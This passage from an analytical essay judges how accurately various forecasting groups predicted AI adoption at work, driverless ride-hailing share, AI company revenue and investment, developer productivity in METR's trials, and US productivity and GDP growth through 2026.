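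That conclusion depends on panelists having used the 2% figure. Some may have ignored it and judged the level directly, for example from how much the people around them use AI. For them, 8% would be a good forecast. We can't tell from the answers whether panelists used the 2%, but LEAP could find out by asking new panelists the same question with the corrected figure.

The same problem affects the 2025 result. The median expert forecast a share of 4%, which looks like a bold forecast if the starting share was 2%, since it would have to double. But it amounts to no change from the corrected figure of 4.1%, and predicting 4.1% would have been very slightly more accurate.

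The level the panel forecast for 2027 looks about right, but it is much harder to argue that the panel understood how fast AI spreads through workplaces. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers, so we have no reason from this question to trust either group over the other.

### Why surveys of AI use disagree

The several measures of AI use that could test a forecast give very different figures. The table shows the share each measure gave in mid-2026.

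| What is counted | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI in their job at all | Gallup | 52% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | St. Louis Fed tracker | 45.2% |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job last week | St. Louis Fed tracker | 39.2% |
| Workers who use AI at least a few times a week | Gallup | 30% |
| Firms that use AI | Census Bureau | 22% |
| Workers who use AI every day | Gallup | 15% |
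| Work hours in which people use generative AI | St. Louis Fed tracker | 6.3% |

The Gallup figures come from Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), and the 45.2% comes from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The Census Bureau's figure for firms was about 22% in July, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

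Whether a forecast of AI use at work was accurate depends on how often workers must use AI to be counted. Judged against a single Gallup poll, a forecast that 30% of American workers would be using AI by mid-2026 would have been much too low for any use, exactly right for use a few times a week, and twice the actual figure for daily use.

Estimates of AI use among workers vary largely because surveys differ in how often someone must use AI to be counted. Gallup's highest figure includes people who use AI only a few times a year, as Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* notes about an earlier round. The St. Louis Fed tracker's measure of hours is at the other extreme, because it gives little weight to people who use AI for ten minutes a week. Dividing 6.3% by 39.2% suggests that people who used generative AI in the past week used it for about 16%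 of their work hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

The gap between the share of firms that use AI and the share of workers who do has a different cause. The Census Bureau's business survey counts each firm once, whatever its size. If two of ten firms have 170 workers each and use AI, while the other eight have 12 workers each and don't, only 20% of the firms use AI, but 78% of workers are at a firm that does. If half of the workers at the two large firms use AI themselves, 39% of all workers use it.

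These invented figures are close to the real ones for late 2025. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys and found that about 18% of firms used AI and 41% of workers used generative AI for work, while 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. He thinks differences in who or what each survey counts probably explain most of the variation. The Census Bureau's own data show the same gap. About 55% of the workers it surveyed said they used AI on the job, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*.

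Allen also suggests that managers and employees know different things, and that people disagree about how much use is enough to mention. A manager may not know that her staff paste emails into a chatbot, or may not think it worth reporting. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, 34% of businesses surveyed in and around Missouri in May 2026 said that a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly. Such a firm could reasonably answer either yes or no when asked whether it uses AI. Workers can underreport too. Forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* note that some people think only of chatbots and overlook the AI in their other software.

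Changes in method also make the forecasts harder to judge. According to Allen, the Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, and the Bureau then changed its method. Under the new method, the share rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% the following July, a pace of about 35% a year. Growth may have slowed, or the new method may produce smaller percentage increases because it starts from a higher level. A forecast made under the old method and scored under the new one would have the same flaw as LEAP's forecasts of work hours.

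Whether AI use is speeding up also depends on the measure. In the St. Louis Fed tracker, the share of workers who use generative AI for their job rose by about 4 points in the year to the third quarter of 2025, from 33.3% to 37.4%, and then by almost 8 points in the next nine months. Over those nine months, the share of work hours spent using it rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 points in the nine months before. This may be because many of the new users don't use AI much yet. Forecasters could cite the hours as evidence of slow adoption or the number of users as evidence of fast adoption.

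A clear definition makes it possible to score a forecast, but the right measure depends on the argument. Gallup's 52% is the natural choice for showing how many people have any experience of AI. Hours are a better measure of how much work AI could be changing, since a worker who tries a chatbot twice a year has hardly changed how she works. Defenders of cautious forecasters mostly argue about how much work is changing, so they can fairly use the low figure for hours, provided they also score the forecasts against it.

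A forecaster who used the personal computer as a base rate would have expected fairly quick adoption of generative AI at work, and would have been roughly right. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that workers took up generative AI about as fast as they had taken up the personal computer, counting from the first mass-market version of each. When the economists included use at home, they found that generative AI had spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet.

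### Use outside work

Americans have taken up AI faster in their private lives than at work. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI outside work rose from 36.0% to 48.7%, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, which draws on the St. Louis Fed tracker. That rise of 12.7 percentage points was about three times the rise in use at work. An employer may need to approve a tool, train people and check that client data stays private, while someone at home can just open a website. Anyone who judged overall AI adoption by firms' use would have missed much of this growth.

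LEAP's main question about private use concerns companionship. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship at least once a day by 2030, and 30% by 2040. In July 2025 the figure was 6%, according to a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

The forecast for 2030 comes due in January 2031, and the result could depend heavily on the wording of the poll LEAP uses to score it. AP-NORC let respondents decide what companionship meant. LEAP will also accept polls that ask about emotional support and social interaction, and many people might say yes to those even if they would never call a chatbot a companion. The reported share could therefore rise a good deal without any change in behaviour.

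### Self-driving taxis

LEAP also asked what share of US ride-hailing trips, such as Uber or Lyft rides, would be driverless. This is a much better test of caution than the question about work hours, because superforecasters and experts disagreed sharply on it.

| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% |
| Public | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% |

The organisers estimated that 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips were driverless in late 2024, but their count of driverless rides came from April 2025. Waymo, then the only company offering such trips in the US, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week that month. That is about 36,000 a day, out of roughly 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day nationwide. If the national total stays the same, the superforecasters' 2% for 2027 would mean about 1.9 million driverless rides a week, and the experts' 7% would mean about 6.7 million.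 The experts' 20% for 2030 would mean about 19 million a week.

Panelists who gave high forecasts pointed to Waymo's safety record and rapid expansion, and some thought Tesla could put a huge number of cars on the road if its software worked. Those who gave low forecasts said Waymo had to adapt its system to each new city and charged more than Uber and Lyft, and that snow, local rules and opposition from drivers would slow it. Several also cited earlier promises about self-driving cars that were not kept. This last point is close to a base-rate argument, but it is misleading if the technology now works.

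One panelist calculated that if Waymo's fleet kept growing at the rate the company planned for 2026, about 2.3 times a year, it would provide 1.4% of trips in January 2028 and 18% in January 2031. The superforecasters would then be close to right about 2027, while the experts' forecast would be about five times the actual share. For 2030, the experts would be close and the superforecasters' 8% would be less than half the actual share. If the superforecasters' cautious forecast for 2027 proves right, that would therefore be little evidence about which group is right about 2030.

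## How well did they forecast AI revenue and investment?

Revenue forecasts are the best evidence against the idea that cautious forecasters did well outside benchmarks. Even people with very bold views of AI forecast only about half of the revenue that the leading companies were earning by the end of 2025. Forecasts of investment, data centres and electricity are much harder to judge, because most of them run to 2030. Revenue forecasts can also be too high, as OpenAI's own forecast for late 2026 seems to have been.

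### The forecast for the end of 2025

The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue run rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI.

The outcome was therefore 1.9 times the forecast. Epoch AI puts the run rate a year earlier at about $6.4 billion ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic), so it grew roughly 4.8-fold in 2025 and doubled about every 5.3 months. Converted into time, the miss was

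5.3 × log₂(30.4 ÷ 16) ≈ 5 months.

At a steady pace, the companies would have passed $16 billion around the end of July. The respondents expected a gain of $9.6 billion and the actual gain was $24 billion, a ratio of expected to actual gain of 0.40. Their lowest ratio on the five benchmarks was 0.57, for Cybench.

In the respondents' defense, the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. It put the combined run rate at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times that figure. The same growth from the more current figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $21.8 billion, still 28% below the outcome and about two and a half months late. By this estimate, the outdated figure explains about half of the miss.

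Epoch AI's own check is less favorable to the forecasters. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Applying that growth to the corrected starting figure gives between $12.8 billion and $19.2 billion.

Respondents may also have confused run rate with booked revenue. Revenue is growing so fast that this confusion could explain the entire forecast error. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Multiplying the headcount by the revenue per employee in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives booked revenue of about $35 billion over the previous twelve months.

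There is little sign that many respondents made this mistake. The survey's starting figures were run rates, so anyone who multiplied them by an expected growth rate would have produced a run rate too. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to revenue for the full year. The other 22 did not make clear which they meant.

This miss weakens the case for caution. These respondents expected a lot from AI and still underestimated revenue, so people who expected less would probably have underestimated it by more.

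### What other forecasters and the companies expected

Superforecasters' forecasts for the same date would be a more direct test. The closest substitutes are forecasts from two very small groups on Metaculus, both drawn from communities interested in AI safety. By early 2025, seven people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), and their median was $15.7 billion. Nine people answered the same question when Metaculus (2025) ran it again in February 2025, and their median was $18.2 billion. The outcome was above the upper quartile of both groups, but only slightly above the first group's, which was $29.8 billion.

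Companies know their own orders and prices, but Anthropic was also surprised by its growth. Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Dario Amodei, the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026. That quarter was exceptional, and Anthropic's trailing twelve-month revenue rose about thirteenfold over the year to September 2026. The plan was therefore too low, but by much less than the first-quarter rate suggests.

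Simple trend extrapolation would have predicted Anthropic's revenue well. Anthropic booked $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Someone who assumed that 2024's 9.4-fold growth would repeat would have forecast $3.6 billion for 2025, about four-fifths of the actual figure. Repeating 2025's 11.9-fold growth gives about $55 billion for 2026. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and will finish the year with about $53 billion if it keeps earning at October's rate.

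Forecasters in 2024 did not have these exact figures, which Anthropic published only when it prepared to go public in October 2026. The method will also fail at some point. Another year of twelvefold growth would put Anthropic's revenue above $600 billion in 2027.

OpenAI's recent forecast, by contrast, was too high. The company ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. That was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The same people mostly blamed the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, a disappointing model can stop a fast-growing company's revenue from rising within two months, and forecasters who simply extend the trend won't predict this.

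### Where revenue stands in late 2026

| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Survey organisers' total |
| Anthropic | End of September 2026 | $71 billion | Company disclosure |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company disclosure |
| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | $50 billion | Press reports |
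| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic disclosed them to prospective investors alongside its accounts. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not verify the November figure for OpenAI, though Reuters had reported $50 billion for September from its own source.

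Writing in *Scoop* in late September, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue higher, near $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the $10 billion in revenue that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reported for the whole third quarter. A run rate of $70 billion in September would mean about $5.8 billion in that month alone, leaving about $2.1 billion each for July and August. That is slightly less than an average month in the previous quarter, even though sales were growing quickly.

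The latest figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $131 billion, more than four times the total for all three companies at the end of 2025. The sum is only a rough guide. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI also calculates its annualised figure by combining active subscriptions with a projection of recent usage, rather than multiplying one month's revenue by twelve.

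Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow about 4.7-fold in a year, roughly the pace that the AI Digest respondents failed to foresee for 2025. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier, so the respondents' assumption of two- to threefold growth would have been about right for OpenAI over that period but far too low for Anthropic.

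### Investment, data centres and electricity

Most of LEAP's forecasts of AI revenue and investment are for 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers, as reported by Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast for 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI worldwide, per year | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion | 2 times |
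| Capacity of very large data centres worldwide | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts | 2.6 times |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 7% | 7 times |
| Valuation per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million (2025) | $20 million | 1.4 times |

The investment forecast looks the most cautious. Doubling in six years means growing about 12% a year. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that suppliers and other business partners agreed in November 2026 to put $26 billion into Anthropic. OpenAI had recently completed an $11 billion part of its own funding round. Together, these two deals are worth more than a quarter of the 2024 global total.

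Even so, the forecast could turn out right, or too high, while AI spending rises sharply. LEAP uses a series from Our World in Data that covers only certain private deals. It may leave out spending by listed companies, data centres, chip manufacturing and government funding. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale that month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, but a series limited to private deals would probably not count most of it. As more AI companies go public, private investment could fall even if total investment does not.

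Spending by the largest technology companies has grown much faster than LEAP's investment forecast. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). LEAP asked about a different quantity, so this doesn't show that its panel was wrong. But LEAP's figure would already be far too low as a forecast of total AI investment.

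The median superforecaster expected data centres to reach 86 gigawatts by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 83. The difference between superforecasters and experts was not statistically significant. All three groups' forecasts fell within the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts, and the superforecasters' was almost exactly at its midpoint. Using a specialist forecast in this way may be sensible, but it means the superforecasters will probably be about as accurate as the IEA.

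The companies' plans suggest that construction will continue quickly. Anthropic has committed to spend about $452 billion by the end of 2030, almost all of it on computing, and OpenAI has made computing commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade. The companies will spend some of this money on renting capacity that the IEA has already counted, and either could cut its plans if revenue is lower than expected. We therefore can't use the commitments to judge whether 92 gigawatts is too low.

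Spending plans can also change quickly. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. Anthropic's November filing listed $900.9 billion in commitments, but Observer cautions that much of that spending runs to 2045, so the two totals cover different periods.

The electricity forecast is much bolder than the other three. The median expert expected AI's share of US electricity to rise sevenfold to 7% by 2030, and then only to 12% by 2040. The panel therefore did not simply stay near present values on every question.

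The median expert's forecast for valuations in 2026 ranged from $13 million per employee at the 25th percentile to $21 million at the 75th. Anthropic was far above this range, at roughly $190 million per employee, based on about 5,300 employees and a valuation of about $1.02 trillion at the top of its proposed price range. However, LEAP's question covers a group of companies, and a company with so few employees may have little effect on the group's figure.

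LEAP asked when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. Superforecasters were the most cautious group, with a median of the end of 2033, compared with 2032 for experts and 2031 for the public. All three groups gave it a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### Does revenue show that people find AI useful?

Patel and Epoch AI draw opposite conclusions from AI revenue. Patel focuses on how small it is, and even $131 billion is less than 1% of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. Epoch AI suggests, based on how fast revenue is growing, that AI may be becoming useful faster than people with either short or long timelines predicted. Both can be right, because revenue can be small and still grow very quickly. But the AI Digest question was about revenue one year ahead, which depended far more on the growth rate than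 on how far revenue was below knowledge workers' earnings.

A defender of cautious forecasts could reply that revenue and investment mostly measure enthusiasm, which is a good objection to using valuations as evidence. Reports before Anthropic's share sale suggested a value of about $2 trillion, roughly twice what its proposed price range implied. The shares later fell below their listing price and then rose to 45% above it. Anthropic's products can't have changed in value that much within weeks. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) also reports that investors increasingly doubt that spending on data centres and chips will pay off quickly.

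The objection is weaker for revenue, since customers have to keep paying. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much its customers use its models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The company also reports *net revenue retention* of about 900%. On the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier, including those who have since left, now spend about nine times as much in total. As a group, these customers chose to buy much more after a year of experience with the models, which makes it less likely that they are wasting money on a fashionable tool.

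Low prices could still exaggerate the demand. OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively, and its operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue of $10 billion. Some of its customers might leave if prices rose to cover costs. Selling below cost explains much less of Anthropic's growth, because its operating loss was only $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by its rising valuation.

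Anthropic's growth did not come only from a few heavy users. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Another 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rival AI companies that used Claude's answers to train their own models, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If we remove both groups and assume they don't overlap, about $22.6 billion remains, which is almost nine times Anthropic's entire revenue in the same months of 2025.

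The number of customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months also grew, from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. These customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. But large companies are a small minority of all firms, so these sales barely affect the share of firms that use AI.

Deals among AI companies distort investment figures more than revenue figures. Google, Microsoft and Broadcom have invested in Anthropic and also supply it with chips or computing. If a supplier invests $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it all on the supplier's chips, the deal adds $5 billion to both AI investment and the supplier's sales, but nothing to Anthropic's revenue. It would inflate Anthropic's revenue only if the supplier also bought more of Anthropic's products in return.

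The forecast of $16 billion was still too low despite these objections, because the question was about revenue from any source. Even as an estimate of what customers really valued, the forecast would look right only if nearly half of the $30.4 billion didn't reflect that value.

The defender has a stronger case that revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use AI. If net revenue retention has its usual meaning, existing customers supplied roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue by late 2026, and their higher spending explains most of its growth. OpenAI's revenue also grew faster than its customer base. It rose by nearly half in the third quarter, while the number of paying ChatGPT customers rose only slightly, to about 100 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Those customers were 8.5% of weekly users, so most people who use ChatGPT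 don't pay for it.

AI revenue could multiply while the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI rose only slightly, partly because customers increasingly pay for *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic says agents need more computing than its other products. A programmer who leaves several agents running all afternoon may cost her employer far more in AI fees than a colleague who spends the afternoon asking a chatbot questions, but the two could count equally in a survey of work hours. A forecaster could therefore predict the spread of AI among workers almost perfectly and still greatly underestimate spending on it.

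## How well did they forecast productivity, jobs and growth?

Few forecasts of AI's effect on the economy can be checked yet. The clearest case so far is an experiment on software developers. Economists and AI specialists expected AI to save the developers a lot of time, but it slowed them down, so a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate than either group's. Cautious forecasting has done worse on US productivity, which has grown faster than a well-known sceptic bet it would, although AI probably explains only a small part of that growth.

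### The trial that found a slowdown

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI makes experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

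Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers described the tasks before the flip, they could not save the easy ones for AI. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When they used AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

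METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It gave them details of the study design and the projects, and paid them more for more accurate forecasts. The table shows the forecasts and the result as the number of minutes a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
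| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| No-change forecast | 100 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 102 to 139 minutes. Even the lower end is 26 minutes above the developers' forecast, and further above the experts'.

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions of how long each task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

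Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were old and averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI tools lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up from working on a project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. Most of these causes would matter much less to someone starting a small new project.

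The unusual setting only partly excuses the experts' forecasts, because they knew about the developers' experience and the size of the projects. Two earlier experiments had found that AI sped up coding by 56% and 21%, both on artificial tasks. The experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% are almost exactly halfway between those results. They may have used those results as a base rate. If so, they chose a poor comparison but were not especially optimistic about AI.

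The result of METR's trial supports the idea that people expect too much from AI at work. It can't show that superforecasters would have avoided the mistake, because METR did not survey them.

### What changed by 2026

The slowdown probably did not last. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

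METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too small, because the developers who expected the most from AI were increasingly unwilling to work without it. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

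If the returning developers were about 18% faster by late 2025, the original developers' forecast of 24% was wrong for early 2025 but fairly close less than a year later. The forecasters still deserve their bad score, because the question was about early-2025 tools. But someone who correctly expected no benefit in early 2025 may have been wrong if they still expected none at the end of the year.

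More recent estimates of the benefit are much larger but come from weaker methods. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. These answers should be discounted heavily, because developers in the trial had also reported a benefit in early 2025, when AI was slowing them down. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

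METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the staff worked about 1.5 to 13 times faster, but METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true benefit, partly because people may use an agent for tasks they would never have spent hours doing by hand.

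### A bet on US productivity

Even if AI makes some programmers much faster, the effect on a whole economy could be small. Economists usually measure that effect with *labour productivity*, or output per hour worked. US labour productivity had grown by 1% to 1.5% a year since the early 2000s, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects new technology to speed up productivity growth, bet $400 against Robert Gordon, an economist who doubts it will. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to the terms quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Gordon took the cautious side, since he wins even if productivity grows somewhat faster than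 its recent average.

He is well behind. Productivity grew by 2.2% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth would have to slow to about 1% a year from now on for the decade's average to end at 1.8%. If it returned to its 2007 to 2019 rate, Brynjolfsson would still win.

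In October 2025, 13 people answering Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* (2023) gave a 48% chance that US growth would pass that mark over the decade. Growth had averaged 2.0% a year from 2019 to that autumn, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. A forecast near 50% was sensible, because growth then needed to average about 1.5% a year for the rest of the decade, the same as its average from 2007 to 2019. By August 2026 the Metaculus forecast had risen to 66%.

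Brynjolfsson's position improved partly because old data was revised. Productivity grew by only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is too little to raise the long-run average from 2.0% to 2.2%, so government statisticians must also have raised their estimates for earlier years.

Revisions to official data can change how accurate a short-term forecast looks. Economists expected productivity to grow at an annualised rate of 1.9% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the first official estimate was 2.8%, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later cut its estimate to 1.8%, only 0.1 percentage points below the forecast, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. For the third quarter of 2026, economists expected 3.0% and the first estimate, which could also be revised, was 3.6%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity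 Surges More Than Expected In Q3* (2026).

### Is AI behind the rise?

Most of the rise is probably due to things other than AI. Productivity was already growing by about 2% a year when few firms used AI, so AI can't have caused all of it.

Productivity is now about 4.7% higher than if it had kept growing by 1.5% a year after 2019, and by a rough calculation AI might explain a little over a quarter of that gain. Workers use generative AI for 6.3% of their hours. If they get 20% more done in those hours, total output per hour is about 1.3% higher. For AI to explain the whole gain, workers would have to get about 75% more done in the hours when they use it. The 20% is only an assumption, and METR's first trial shows that such numbers can't be taken for granted.

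Under the same assumption, the best-known low estimate of AI's effect looks too cautious. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of growth that extra work and investment don't explain. He argued that most of the tasks AI can affect are either of little value or beyond what it can yet do reliably. A gain of 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be about 0.35 points a year, five times his estimate. But his estimate would be right if workers get only 4% more done in the hours when they use AI.

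*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects much higher estimates published by other economists. One group expects AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP, and another expects 0.5 to 1.3, so the highest estimate is almost twenty times Acemoglu's.

Official data can't yet show who is right. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth over the four quarters of 2025 at 2.8%, and the Bureau soon revised this to 2.5%. This 0.3-point revision is more than four times the yearly effect Acemoglu expects from AI.

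Investment makes the data harder still to interpret. Labour productivity growth has three parts:

labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + gains from a more skilled workforce

If capital earns a third of all income and building data centres raises capital per hour worked by 3% in a year, labour productivity would rise by about 1% even if nobody had found a better way to work. RAND, a research organisation, warns that a temporary investment surge like this can give a misleading signal about long-term growth. The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet is on labour productivity, so an investment boom in AI could help Brynjolfsson win before AI has made other businesses more efficient.

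Large gains in a small industry also add little to national productivity growth. Syverson (2026) calculates each sector's contribution by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. A sector with 4% of the hours would have to become 10% more productive every year to add 0.4 percentage points to national growth. AI could therefore transform programming, and Acemoglu's low estimate for the whole economy could still be roughly correct.

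### Growth to 2030 and 2050

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked them to forecast the US economy and to estimate how likely each of three scenarios was to best match AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks.

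The table gives the average probability each group gave to moderate or rapid progress and the group's median forecasts. Growth is the yearly rise in GDP after inflation.

| | Moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Growth, 2045–2049, with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
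| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups expect AI to improve a lot by 2030 but US economic growth to stay close to its 2021–2025 average of about 2.4% a year. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, they expect growth of only 3.5% by mid-century, a rate the country has not exceeded over any ten-year period since 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. They are very unsure about this forecast, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%.

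The economists' most common reason was that new technologies take a long time to affect productivity. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of AI's benefits. They expected shortages of power and chips to limit how much AI could run. Some thought very rapid progress could hurt growth by causing unrest or putting many people out of work.

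These forecasts look cautious compared with the claims of people who expect explosive growth, but not compared with official forecasts. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were for growth of 1.9% to 2.1% a year from 2025 to 2029. Only the White House budget office's forecast, at 2.8%, was higher than the economists' forecast.

It is too early to count any of this as a success for cautious forecasters, because the earliest growth forecasts cover the years to the end of 2029. Even if growth is exactly 2.5%, a no-change forecast of 2.4% will have been almost as accurate. The rapid-scenario forecasts may never be tested, because the survey's respondents think that scenario is unlikely.

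The superforecasters' answers also fit poorly with the idea that they misjudge AI's abilities but understand its effects. They were more cautious than the economists about how fast AI would improve, giving slow progress a 45% chance compared with the economists' 39%. Superforecasters did badly on this kind of question in the XPT. They also expected no rise in TFP growth by 2050. But they expected more growth than the economists did if AI progress is rapid, so they were less cautious about what very capable AI would do.

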